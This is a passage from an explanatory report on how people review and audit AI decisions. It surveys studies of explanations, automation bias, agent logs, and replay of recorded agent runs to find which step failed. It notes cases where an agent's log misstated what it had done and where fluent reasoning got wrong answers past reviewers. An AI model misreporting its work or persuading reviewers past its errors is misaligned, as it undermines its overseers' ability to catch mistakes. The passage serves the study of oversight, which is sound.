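An insulin study comes close in one respect, because its AI recommends an action. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, clinicians chose a dose alone, again after seeing the AI's dose, and a third time after seeing its reasons. In ten cases, the researchers secretly replaced the reasons with scrambled ones. But clinicians always saw the reasons after they had already chosen twice, and the researchers altered only the reasons, not the doses. This design can test whether bad reasons sway clinicians, but not how well good reasons help them reject a bad dose.

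In a larger randomized experiment, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan (*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, 2026). One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with almost no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasons. Radiologists who saw the reasons were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with almost no explanation, and 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI.

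The reasons may not explain all of the improvement. GPT-4 also got slightly more cases right when asked for step-by-step reasoning, 80% compared with 75% when it gave the diagnosis alone. Since radiologists followed correct advice about nine times in ten, this could account for up to 4.5 of the 7.2 points. Radiologists shown the reasons were still more accurate after a statistical model adjusted for whether the AI was right. But when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the AI's correctness was the same in every format, the reasons made no significant difference. They point out that this check also drops the cases where the AI's help mattered most.

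The important figure for an overseer is how often the radiologists accepted a wrong diagnosis, which was 25% to 31% of the time when they saw the diagnosis alone and 30% when they also saw reasons. These rates show no benefit from adding reasons, although Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the reasons helped radiologists identify the AI's errors. The radiologists also followed a correct diagnosis 94% of the time when its reasons were faulty and 91% when its reasons were sound, so the quality of the reasons probably didn't influence them much.

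Radiologists did worse with the ranked list, adopting the AI's first choice 63% to 80% of the time when it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages doctors from considering other diagnoses. The comparison is rough, because the AI was wrong in only four to seven cases per format, and not always in the same ones. The result is still a warning for the shop, whose diagnosis record also lists possible causes in order of probability.

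Visual explanations have not helped much either. A review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% when the AI also highlighted the parts of the scan behind its prediction. The increase from adding highlights wasn't statistically significant.

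### When reviewers can't check the answer

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, deliberately gave people answers they couldn't verify. They showed high-school graduates science and maths problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges, with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

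The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. The other groups also saw the model's full reasoning, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against the answer.

Palod and colleagues report each group's precision and recall. *Precision* is the share of accepted answers that were right, and *recall* is the share of right answers that people accepted. Because half the answers were wrong, these two figures also give the share of wrong answers that people accepted:

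wrong answers accepted = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

For the answer alone, this is 0.609 × 0.467 / 0.533, or about 53%.

| What people saw | Precision | Recall | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 53.3% | 60.9% | 53% |
| Full reasoning | 57.9% | 76.0% | 55% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 55.4% | 64.6% | 52% |
| Argument for the answer | 56.2% | 75.0% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 59.1% | 67.7% | 47% |

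The full reasoning therefore didn't help people catch errors. In the paper's own count of accepted wrong answers, the first two groups are even closer, at 54.2% and 54.0%. People who saw the full reasoning accepted many more right answers but hardly any more wrong ones, which doesn't quite fit Palod and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is right. In an audit, people shown the full reasoning would have raised fewer false alarms and missed about as many errors.

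Showing reviewers arguments on both sides looks better than showing them the answer alone, but the sample is small. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the difference between 53% and 47% comes from six or seven judgements. The true effect could plausibly range from 7 points worse to 21 points better.

Palod and colleagues call the share of accepted answers that are wrong *false trust*. This rate can mislead a team that tracks it to judge reviewers, because it falls whenever the AI improves, even if the reviewers don't. If reviewers accepted 53% of wrong answers and 61% of right ones, their false-trust rate would be about 47% when half the answers were wrong, but about 9% when one in ten was.

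Participants were also poor judges of which explanations helped them. They most often rated the one-sided argument as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, even though another model had written it afterwards. Those who found the full reasoning helpful accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, while those who didn't accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. So the shop can't find out whether diagnoses help its reviewer just by asking her.

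Unlike the shop's reviewer, who can open the traffic graph, these participants had nothing to check the reasoning against except their own knowledge.

### Missing steps are the hardest to notice

Some kinds of error are easier to find in written reasoning than others. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) showed 800 people one example each of an AI's judgement of whether the behaviour in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable, along with its reasoning. The researchers had left some of the reasoning intact and altered the rest by inserting a contradiction, inventing a detail or removing an important step. Each person answered whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

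| Change to the reasoning | Readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |
| Missing step | 39.4% |
| None | 15.5% |

The last row matters because some readers would report an error whether or not there was one. If 15.5% of readers did so, only about 28% of the others noticed the missing step, compared with 63% for contradictions and 60% for invented details. These figures may still be too high, since readers didn't have to identify the error they reported.

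Park and colleagues also found that missing steps were the most common fault in the unaltered reasoning of six models, and that models asked to find errors overlooked missing steps more often than the other two kinds of fault. A shop that replaced its reviewer with a second model would therefore probably have the same problem. A standard form exposes some gaps, but not a cause the agent never listed or an influence the diagnosis omits, such as a customer's membership.

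Confident wording also made errors harder to find. Words such as "obvious" and "without doubt" reduced the odds that a reader would report an error by about 39%, which would lower a 60% chance to about 48%. The wording didn't make readers agree with the AI more or report more trust in it, so a survey of their opinions would have missed the effect. The shop could ask its agent to use neutral wording, which takes no extra time from the reviewer.

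This experiment can't show whether reasoning helps reviewers overall, because every reviewer saw some reasoning. Moral judgements are also harder to verify than the cause of a time-out.

### Physicians reviewing an AI's diagnosis and plan

Google's g-AMIE study used a more realistic form of review. The system interviews a patient by text without giving medical advice, then writes a SOAP note and drafts a message to the patient. A physician reads the note and draft alongside the transcript, edits them, and decides whether to send the message. Vedadi and colleagues tested this process on 60 cases played by actors. For comparison, early-career physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants interviewed the same patients under the same rules. The reviewing physicians didn't know who had written each note.

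Physicians took about 40% less time to review g-AMIE's work than physicians in an earlier study took to conduct a full consultation by text. Most of that saving presumably came from not having to interview the patient. A note with only the plan might have saved at least as much time, because the reviewers found g-AMIE's notes long and tiring to edit.

The edits rarely improved the diagnoses. Independent physicians rated the diagnostic quality better after editing in four of 60 cases, the same in 43 and worse in 13. The reviewers improved 12 of the early-career physicians' cases and 10 of those by the nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

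This is less bad than it sounds. The AI's first diagnosis was right in 81.7% of cases, so its reviewers had less to correct than those who received the other groups' notes. Reviewers also made edits that the independent physicians may not have valued, such as changes for billing or to make the message clearer to the patient. According to Vedadi and colleagues, reviewers consistently corrected details that the AI had invented or misremembered. In one of its more serious mistakes, the AI missed a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore treated gallbladder inflammation as less likely. A reviewer could have found the mistake in that argument by comparing it with the transcript, but not by reading the plan alone.

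Many reviewers shortened the notes by deleting the AI's justification for its diagnosis. That may have made the notes easier to read, but it would have left later auditors with less to check. A shop should keep the original record even if its reviewer prefers a shorter one.

The study doesn't isolate the effect of showing the diagnosis, because every reviewer saw one alongside the plan. The researchers also didn't plant known errors or give the groups the same mistakes to find. The experiment compares three kinds of author, and the time saving comes from a comparison with a different study.

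### Automation bias

A stated diagnosis is also a suggestion, and people tend to accept suggestions from machines even when other information contradicts them. This is called *automation bias*. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the medical evidence, including an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggestion, supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

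| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. The table probably exaggerates the harm of wrong suggestions because it compares them with right ones, so the difference also includes the benefit of good advice. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of real screening systems, and no patient's care depended on the ratings.

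An AI's failure to flag a problem can also mislead people. In a small eye-tracking study that Sánchez also describes, ten British readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. When the AI failed to flag a cancer, their median detection rate was 39%, compared with 71% for the same cancers without AI. At the shop, a diagnosis that doesn't mention the two o'clock release might also make the reviewer less likely to look at it.

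Training doesn't reliably prevent this. In another trial in the review, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six cases. Those who received advice with serious errors in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course reduced the harm. In another experiment, wrong advice did about as much damage when physicians thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from AI, so some of the problem may be how people take advice from any source.

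A 2023 trial in the medical journal JAMA, led by Sarah Jabbour, tested whether 457 hospital clinicians would resist an AI's mistake when an explanation exposed it. Malcom and Smith describe the trial in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The clinicians judged whether patients with breathing failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI models were deliberately biased, for example by rating pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw a heat map of the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had used. For a biased model, the map might highlight low bone density, which has nothing to do with pneumonia.

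| AI advice | Change in accuracy without heat map | Change in accuracy with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to the clinicians' 73.0% accuracy without AI. With biased models, the heat map reduced the harm by only 2.3 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the trial doesn't rule out a useful benefit. A heat map is also harder to interpret than a sentence. A clinician who read "pneumonia, because the patient is over 80" might have objected at once, but the trial didn't test written reasons.

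### What the reviewer knows and the agent doesn't

A reviewer often has information that isn't in the logs. She may know that a colleague started a large data export at two o'clock, which would explain the time-outs without any leak. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested whether people still use such information after reading an AI's reasoning.

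Their 752 participants decided whether to hire imaginary candidates. For the first 20 candidates, both the participants and the AI had ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which counted for more than either of the others. The researchers told them that the AI didn't have this rating. For each candidate, participants made their own decision, saw the AI's recommendation, and then made a final decision.

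With the extra rating, participants who saw only the AI's recommendation agreed with it in 77.3% of final decisions. Those who also saw brief reasoning agreed 81.3% of the time, and those who saw longer reasoning 81.7%. The extra rating raised accuracy by 18.2 points in the group without reasoning, 16.2 points with brief reasoning and 15.0 points with longer reasoning.

These differences are small, and people in every group still made good use of what they knew. The gains were smaller partly because reasoning had already modestly improved decisions when participants and the AI had the same information. The rise in agreement is clearer evidence that the reasoning drew people towards an AI they knew was missing something important. The shop's form could include a space for the reviewer to write down what she knows that the agent doesn't, but the experiment didn't test such a reminder.

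### Reviewing software agents

Studies of software agents are closer to the shop's situation but much smaller. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 participants.

In the first, people used the agent's ordinary step-by-step log and often missed small errors that spoiled the result. One participant ordered a pizza, garlic puffs and fries, and believed the log when it listed three items in the basket, though there were only two. A diagnosis record can be wrong in the same way, so each piece of evidence should link to the original graph or log, not the agent's description of it.

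The second study compared three ways of summarising what the agent had done. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the process and the most with a list of what the task required. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. This is weak evidence, from only 12 people, for presenting a diagnosis as separate claims to check instead of as a story.

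In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, by 0.65 standard deviations, but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations.

Programmers make similar mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced code with hidden defects. Those who missed defects were often highly confident. Many ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed the defects, and some saw evidence of a defect but misread it.

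At the shop, a generic check would be to load the payment page, but the page could work for a while even if the agent had the cause wrong. The reviewer would learn more by testing the prediction in the diagnosis record.

### Three ways to organise the review

The shop can change what its reviewer does as well as what she sees. She could make her own diagnosis before reading the agent's, read arguments on both sides, or check the evidence before learning what the agent did. The table gives rough times, assuming that a diagnosis from scratch takes 15 minutes, reading two 250-word arguments takes two minutes, and checking each of the four pieces of evidence in a record takes one minute.

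| Procedure | Extra time per incident | Extra time for 200 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Own diagnosis first | 15 minutes | 50 hours |
| Arguments on both sides | 2 minutes | about 7 hours |
| Evidence before action | 4 minutes | about 13 hours |

A reviewer who makes her own diagnosis before seeing the agent's should be less likely to be led by it. Sánchez recommends a version of this for doctors but presents its benefits as a hypothesis. The protection isn't complete, because participants in the hiring experiment decided for themselves first and the AI's reasoning still swayed them. But everyone in that experiment decided first, so it can't show how much doing so helped.

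This procedure may also make reviewers dismiss good advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved doctors' accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a view, but hardly helped afterwards. The shop might reserve the procedure for incidents where a mistake would be expensive, such as those where the remedy could corrupt saved orders.

The most direct evidence is for showing the reviewer arguments on both sides. It comes from Palod and colleagues, but the difference they found, 53% versus 47%, is uncertain. If those figures carried over to the shop's 40 wrong and 160 right remedies, the reviewer would catch about three more wrong ones and reject about 11 fewer right ones than if she saw the action alone. She would spend a little over two hours reading for each extra error caught, though avoiding false alarms would save her some of that time.

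The opposing argument should also cite something specific to the incident, such as the overnight memory test that the release passed. A reviewer who repeatedly reads "the traffic data might be misleading" will learn to skip it. In the paper's worked example, the model had solved an integral correctly, and the argument against its answer mostly listed mistakes that somebody might make with such a problem. A ranked list of causes isn't a substitute for an opposing argument, because radiologists who were given such lists often adopted a wrong first choice.

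None of these studies directly tested whether it helps to check the evidence before seeing the action, though there are reasons to expect that it would. Park and colleagues found that readers who agreed with the AI's verdict were somewhat less likely to report an error in its reasoning. Agreement may have made them less careful, or they may have agreed because they hadn't noticed the error. Hiding the action would at least prevent the reviewer from approving a rollback she likes and then only glancing at the graph.

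In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI support raised the cancer detection rate of mammography from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 and cut the reading workload by 44%. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when it points to something a doctor can easily check, and least when it offers a fluent conclusion that takes as much work to check as to reach. By this reasoning, "requests have tripled since noon" with a link to the graph should be more useful than a well-argued paragraph about overload.

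The reviewer shouldn't check only the evidence the agent chose, because she could miss whatever it left out. She could also inspect one or two standard sources every time, such as the list of recent releases, before she reads the diagnosis. That would add perhaps another minute.

Software can do some of the checking. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, built a tool that splits a model's reasoning into steps, compares factual claims with web sources, and uses a logic program to test whether each conclusion follows. In interviews, 16 users said it helped them locate errors. But the exam study showed that people can find an explanation helpful without judging answers better, so the tool still needs to be tested on reasoning with known errors.

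The shop could also save time by reviewing only some decisions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, presumably because the second gave better signals about which decisions needed checking. At those rates, the shop would review 78 or 59 of 200 incidents. If the shop uses the agent's stated confidence to choose which incidents to review, it should add a random sample of the rest, because otherwise the reviewer would never see a confident but wrong diagnosis.

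## Replaying a decision to find the step that failed

Some wrong decisions will get past the reviewer. Suppose the payment page starts timing out after a new release. The agent blames a rush of customers and, with the reviewer's approval, adds two servers. An hour later the page fails again and stays down until that evening, when engineers find a memory leak in the release. The stored diagnosis was wrong, but an investigator can't tell from the record whether it led to the wrong remedy, because an agent that adds servers whatever the problem is could have left the same one.

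An investigator can tell these two agents apart by *replay*, which means running a recorded decision again with one input or step changed to see whether the result changes. Replay requires a fuller log than a reviewer needs to check a diagnosis.

### What a replayable log contains

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides an agent's mistakes into four kinds: overlooking an input, misunderstanding it, choosing badly among the possible actions, and carrying out an action badly. Overlooking or misunderstanding an input leads to a wrong diagnosis, and choosing badly leads to a wrong remedy. Mistakes in carrying out an action are easy to forget, but an agent could correctly diagnose a leak, correctly decide to roll back, and then send the command to the wrong service.

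To tell these mistakes apart, an investigator has to know what information the agent had at each step. The table applies the main items on Ezell and colleagues' list to the payment page, along with the options and the diagnosis.

| What to store | Payment-page example | What an investigator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the agent had read by each step | The traffic graph and the support ticket, but not the memory graph | Whether it lacked evidence or misread it |
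| The options it considered | Add servers, roll back, restart or wait | Whether the right remedy was on its list |
| Every version of the diagnosis record | More customers 0.95, memory leak 0.05 | Whether the diagnosis was reasonable at the time |
| The model or rule that chose the action | The model's version, instructions and settings, and the rollback threshold of 0.17 | Whether a recent change caused the error |
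| What each tool did | The command, the response and any error message | Whether the action took effect |
| The means to run the decision again | A copy of the shop's software and data from 14:14, and access to the same model | Whether a different step would have helped |

These logs contain customer data, so the shop can't keep them all forever. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period, and for longer where mistakes are more likely or more harmful. They cite Anthropic's default of 30 days, which would be too short for a shop that discovers corrupted orders at the end of the quarter.

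The last row of the table is the hardest to get right, because programs depend on details that ordinary logs leave out. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states from a test environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. They restored copies of each state and compared them with the original run, using a fixed program instead of a model to rule out variation from the model itself. The copies departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time.

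The copies had restarted the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool failed, instead of continuing from the point the original run had reached. Saving the position in the sequence removed every difference. Before that fix, five copies of the same state had always agreed with one another, so anyone who compared only the copies would have thought the restoration was perfect. The investigator should therefore first replay the decision unchanged and compare it with the original run.

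She also has to decide how closely a replay must match the original. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed 71 failed runs of an agent that operated simulated phone, email and music apps. With the recorded settings, 42 replays matched the original in their printed output, stored data and grade. When Liu and Lu also reset the random-number generator before every interaction, 68 did. Of the 29 that didn't match at first, 25 differed in something as minor as the expiry time of a login token, and only four were known to have ended with different stored data. Rejecting every replay with a mismatch in its text would therefore discard many usable ones. But Liu and Lu replayed recorded commands, and a live agent might react to the changed text.

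Even in a replay, the model's output can vary at random. Shah (2026) notes in *Causal Agent Replay* that hosted models, which companies reach over the internet, vary even at the setting meant to prevent this. The investigator therefore needs repeated runs both with and without the change, as in the paired tests.

### A medical agent designed for replay

*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents Decision2Care, a medical agent that makes these comparisons easy. At each step, a model answers multiple-choice questions, such as which test to order next, by giving a probability for every option, without writing out its reasoning. A program then applies fixed rules. It takes the most probable action, and orders a particular test if the probability that the patient needs it is at least 0.5. The log stores each question with the information available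 at the time, the probabilities, the rule and the result. The main model is JEV, which also appeared in Li and colleagues' tests of models that read a situation correctly but act wrongly.

The researchers ran Decision2Care on 546 past emergency admissions to a Boston hospital, covering 12 diseases. They compared it with MIRA-v2, run on three language models, which is an agent that writes its reasoning and test requests as text.

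| | Decision2Care | MIRA-v2, GPT-OSS-120B | MIRA-v2, GLM-5 | MIRA-v2, Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 86.5% | 86.1% | 89.9% | 91.7% |
| Median time per patient | 2.2 seconds | 92.7 seconds | 92.4 seconds | 100.1 seconds |
| Cost of all 546 cases | $1.31 | $20.50 | $69.10 | $79.70 |

Decision2Care was more than 40 times faster and 16 to 61 times cheaper than MIRA-v2, but it was less accurate than two of the three MIRA-v2 versions. The comparison may slightly favor Decision2Care because it received each patient's recorded history directly, and in 164 admissions that history included events in the emergency department. MIRA-v2 had to question a simulated patient whose instructions limited what it could reveal about those events.

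One patient had pain in the upper right abdomen shortly after having their gallbladder removed. From the history alone, the model gave a probability of 0.89 to an inflamed gallbladder, even though the patient no longer had a gallbladder, and 0.05 to a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs that doctors often miss. The probability of an embolism rose to 0.45 after an abdominal scan and 0.96 after a chest scan, so a reviewer can see that the chest scan settled the diagnosis.

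The reviewer can't conclude that the suspicion of an embolism led the agent to order the chest scan. Bao and colleagues asked the model for the disease probabilities separately, and the program chose the next test using the model's answer to a different question, about which action to take, rather than those probabilities. The two answers are probably consistent because the same model gave both from the same information. The probabilities inform the reviewer but don't constrain what the agent does next.

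The replays provide better evidence of what the final diagnosis depended on. For each admission, Bao and colleagues removed one source of information from the completed chart and had the model repeat the diagnosis. Among 37 patients with pancreatitis, removing the results for lipase and amylase, two enzymes that doctors measure to detect the disease, cut accuracy by 54.1 percentage points, or 20 patients. Removing any other single source did not change accuracy for these patients. Across all 12 diseases, removing CT reports cut accuracy by 24.4 points among patients who had them, while removing routine blood tests, the physical examination or vital signs changed it by at most 1.3 points.

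A source may have mattered even if removing it doesn't change the diagnosis. If two results point to the same disease, the model can reach the same diagnosis with either one removed. These replays also kept the rest of the chart fixed, but an agent without the enzyme results might have ordered something else.

Bao and colleagues then investigated the agent's most confident mistakes. In one run, it was at least 70% confident in 269 of its diagnoses, and 265 of those were correct. In each of the four errors, its confidence had jumped from between 23% and 47% to between 72% and 85% when a single imaging report arrived. Without that report, the agent diagnosed three of the four patients correctly.

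The fourth patient had pancreatitis, but an ultrasound report described the findings as "compatible with acute cholecystitis", an inflamed gallbladder. The agent had never ordered the enzyme tests. When the researchers added the patient's lipase result to the chart, the agent's diagnosis stayed wrong, but its confidence fell to 0.62, low enough to send the case to a clinician. So the agent had given too much weight to one report and failed to look for evidence against it. The replays explain only these four errors, and the same run contained 67 others, in which the agent was less confident.

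One of the four may not have been an error. The scan was taken the day after gallbladder surgery. The agent diagnosed the bleeding described in the scan report, while the hospital had recorded the inflamed gallbladder that led to the operation. Removing the report produced the "correct" answer, even though the agent had read the report accurately.

Replays like these can identify the input behind a diagnosis, but not how the model used it. With the pancreatitis patient, the model may have copied the radiologist's conclusion, or it may have reached the same conclusion from the findings. Either would explain the jump in confidence. Removing the conclusion from the report but keeping the findings would help show which happened. Decision2Care gives no reasons for its diagnoses, so it can't mislead a reviewer with an unfaithful explanation, but it also gives her none to check.

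The treatment stage received both the chart and the diagnosis. Bao and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time from the chart and kept the diagnosis the same. Of the 285 average changes in treatment probabilities they reported, 264 were no larger than 0.05. Repeating the same treatment questions with nothing removed changed the probabilities by 0.012 on average. The small changes after removal are consistent with the treatments following from the diagnosis, though the rest of the chart could also have made up for the missing information.

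### Testing whether a repair works

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, change one of the agent's actions, whereas Bao and colleagues changed what the agent knew. In their tests, an agent works in the simulated back office of an online retailer, where it issues refunds, cancels orders and corrects stock records. When it fails a task, a second model, the investigator, reads the whole run and picks one step and one replacement action. A program restores the back office to its state just before that step, carries out the new action, and lets the original agent continue alone. Canale and Soulis use the result to grade the investigator.

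The program does this five times. It then does the same five times with the agent's original action, because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second attempt without any help. The score is:

causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

If the agent succeeds in four of five runs with the new action and one of five with the old one, the investigator scores 80 − 20 = 60 points. Subtracting the old action's success rate matters a great deal, because the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time when the researchers picked steps at random and repeated the original action.

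Thirteen leading models investigated 62 failures. Grok 4.7 scored highest, at 51.3 points, and Claude Haiku 5.5 lowest, at 32.3. The ranking means little, because none of the differences between models was statistically significant after Canale and Soulis corrected for the number of comparisons. Claude Haiku 5.5's score also rose to 47.4 when they let it reason for longer. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model, perhaps because some runs contained several independent mistakes and the investigating model could correct only one.

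In one failure, a customer was owed compensation for late deliveries, and the agent's email was missing or incomplete. Nine models replaced the email at step 43, and seven of their replacements worked in all five runs, compared with one run in five for the original. Two others had the agent look up an order at step 34, which worked in three of five runs. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed the amount of the last refund at step 42, and the agent then failed every time, although it succeeded in three of five runs with the original refund. A reviewer who only read that diagnosis might have found it plausible, since it was one step away from the step chosen most often.

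Naming the right step is therefore not enough to repair a failure. GPT-6 Astra matched the other models' most common choice of step in 87% of failures, more than any other model, but ranked eighth at repairing them. Results also varied a lot between investigations. When GPT-6 Luna examined the same failures a second time, it chose the same step in 74% of them, and its score on each failure changed by 21 points on average. A shop should investigate an important incident several times and replay the proposed repairs.

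A repair can succeed without showing where the failure began. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. An investigator could fix the outcome either by making the agent read the policy or by correcting the refund. Across all the investigations, replacements that made the agent read something it had skipped scored 41.1 points, and those that redid the faulty operation scored 46.5. Reading the skipped material supplies evidence for a diagnosis, while redoing the operation corrects an action, so a successful repair doesn't show whether the diagnosis or the action had gone wrong.

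Shah also warns that an irrelevant early step can seem important when an investigator has an agent redo it, because the agent then redoes every later decision too and gets another chance at the step that mattered. Shah's solution is to look for the latest step at which deciding again still changes the outcome. In the example of the two refund errors, that would be step 40, the last chance to prevent the failure but not its origin. Shah has tested the method only on small artificial examples with a known cause.

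### Stepping in during the run

Canale and Soulis also tested models as live supervisors. Before every action the agent couldn't undo, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor could allow the action or replace it. It could step in only once per run, and didn't know whether the run would fail. The researchers mixed the 62 failures with 25 runs that were going to succeed, and deducted five points for every intervention, whether or not it helped.

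| Supervisor | Improvement in failing runs | False alarms in 25 successful runs | Overall score after deductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 45.5 points | 2 | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.5 points | 3 | 27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 35.5 points | 1 | 21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 32.9 points | 8 | 19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30.6 points | 3 | 18.1 |

False alarms did almost no harm here. The supervisor usually just issued a refund or sent an email itself, and the agent then completed the task. Not counting the deduction, the false alarms had an average effect of between zero and 0.8 points on the successful runs. GPT-6 Luna's eight false alarms lowered its overall score by about half a point.

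False alarms would matter more in ordinary use, where fewer runs go wrong. In this test, 71% of runs were heading for failure, but the agent chose a wrong remedy in only 40 of the shop's 200 incidents, or 20%. With the same error rates, GPT-6 Luna would raise about 51 false alarms in the other 160 incidents, and Claude Haiku 5.5 about six. GPT-6 Luna's overall score would fall to about 5 points. If each interruption carried a penalty of 20 points instead of five, GPT-6 Luna would score about −2, so the shop would do better without it, while Claude Haiku 5.5 would still score about 2.5. These figures are rough because each false-alarm rate comes from only 25 runs.

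Models that explained failures well weren't always as good at preventing them. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points when it investigated the 62 failures afterwards but 30.6 when it supervised the same cases live. As a supervisor, it mostly told the agent to read something, often well before the step it later blamed for the failure, so the agent could still repeat its mistake. The three other models that did both jobs showed no significant difference between the two scores. These results come from one simulated business, and a single agent produced 41 of the 62 failures.

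Live review also requires an agent to pause before the action that matters. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public papers and documents about AI agents. They found that 37 clearly described activity logs, but only six clearly described where the agent stops for a check. Developers may have such checks without publishing them, but a buyer often couldn't tell from the documentation.

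### Replaying the payment page

In SREGym, Clark and colleagues found that agents repairing online services fixed 68% to 89% of failures after a correct diagnosis and 22% to 62% after a wrong one, depending on the agent and on whether there were unrelated disturbances. Part of this gap may arise because failures that are hard to diagnose are also hard to fix. Replay rules out that explanation by keeping the incident the same and changing only the diagnosis.

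On the Tuesday of the long outage, the agent's record assigned a probability of 0.95 to more customers and 0.05 to a memory leak. The investigator first has to decide what the agent should have written. She now knows that the release had a leak, but the agent couldn't have been certain at 14:15. The memory graph was already climbing, and the shop's past incidents suggested about 0.3, so she writes 0.3. That is above the threshold of 0.17 and should lead to a rollback. If she wrote 1.0, an agent that rolled back only when it was certain would pass her test and still fail in the next real incident.

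She then restores a copy of the shop from that afternoon, complete with its recorded traffic, and runs three versions 20 times each:

1. She changes nothing.
2. She corrects the diagnosis, deletes everything the agent wrote after it, and lets the agent choose a remedy.
3. She keeps the original diagnosis but replaces the new servers with a rollback, and lets the agent continue.

Here are possible results for two agents that had left identical records:

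| Replay | Page stayed up, first agent | Page stayed up, second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 3 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Diagnosis corrected | 18 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Action corrected | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The first agent made a diagnostic error. Once it had the right diagnosis, it usually chose the right remedy, and the success rate rose by 75 percentage points. The second agent kept adding servers even with the corrected diagnosis, so the way it chooses remedies is faulty. Its diagnosis was wrong too, but correcting only the diagnosis would have left the outage nearly unchanged.

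The replay with the corrected action helped both agents equally, so it can't separate the two errors, but it does confirm that a rollback would have worked. If the page had still failed, the investigator would have had to look for another cause, such as a second bug or a rollback command that never took effect. If the agent's original diagnosis had been right, the investigator would have had nothing to correct in the second replay, and a successful third replay would point to the choice of remedy as the error.

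She should also note which remedy the agent tried first. The page stayed up in three of the unchanged runs, perhaps because the agent revised its diagnosis when the time-outs returned. This happened in SREGym, where one agent averaged 3.82 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a right one. If she counted only the final outcome, she would credit the first diagnosis with a recovery that came from a later one.

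For the first agent, the investigator can go back a step and replay the diagnosis. Suppose the support ticket included the phrase "probably the sale again", and the agent never opened the memory graph. If deleting that phrase raises the agent's probability of a leak from 0.05 to 0.3, the phrase misled the agent. If only adding the memory graph raises the probability, the agent missed evidence it should have looked for, as Decision2Care did with the enzyme tests. If neither change helps, the agent probably had the evidence it needed and weighed it badly.

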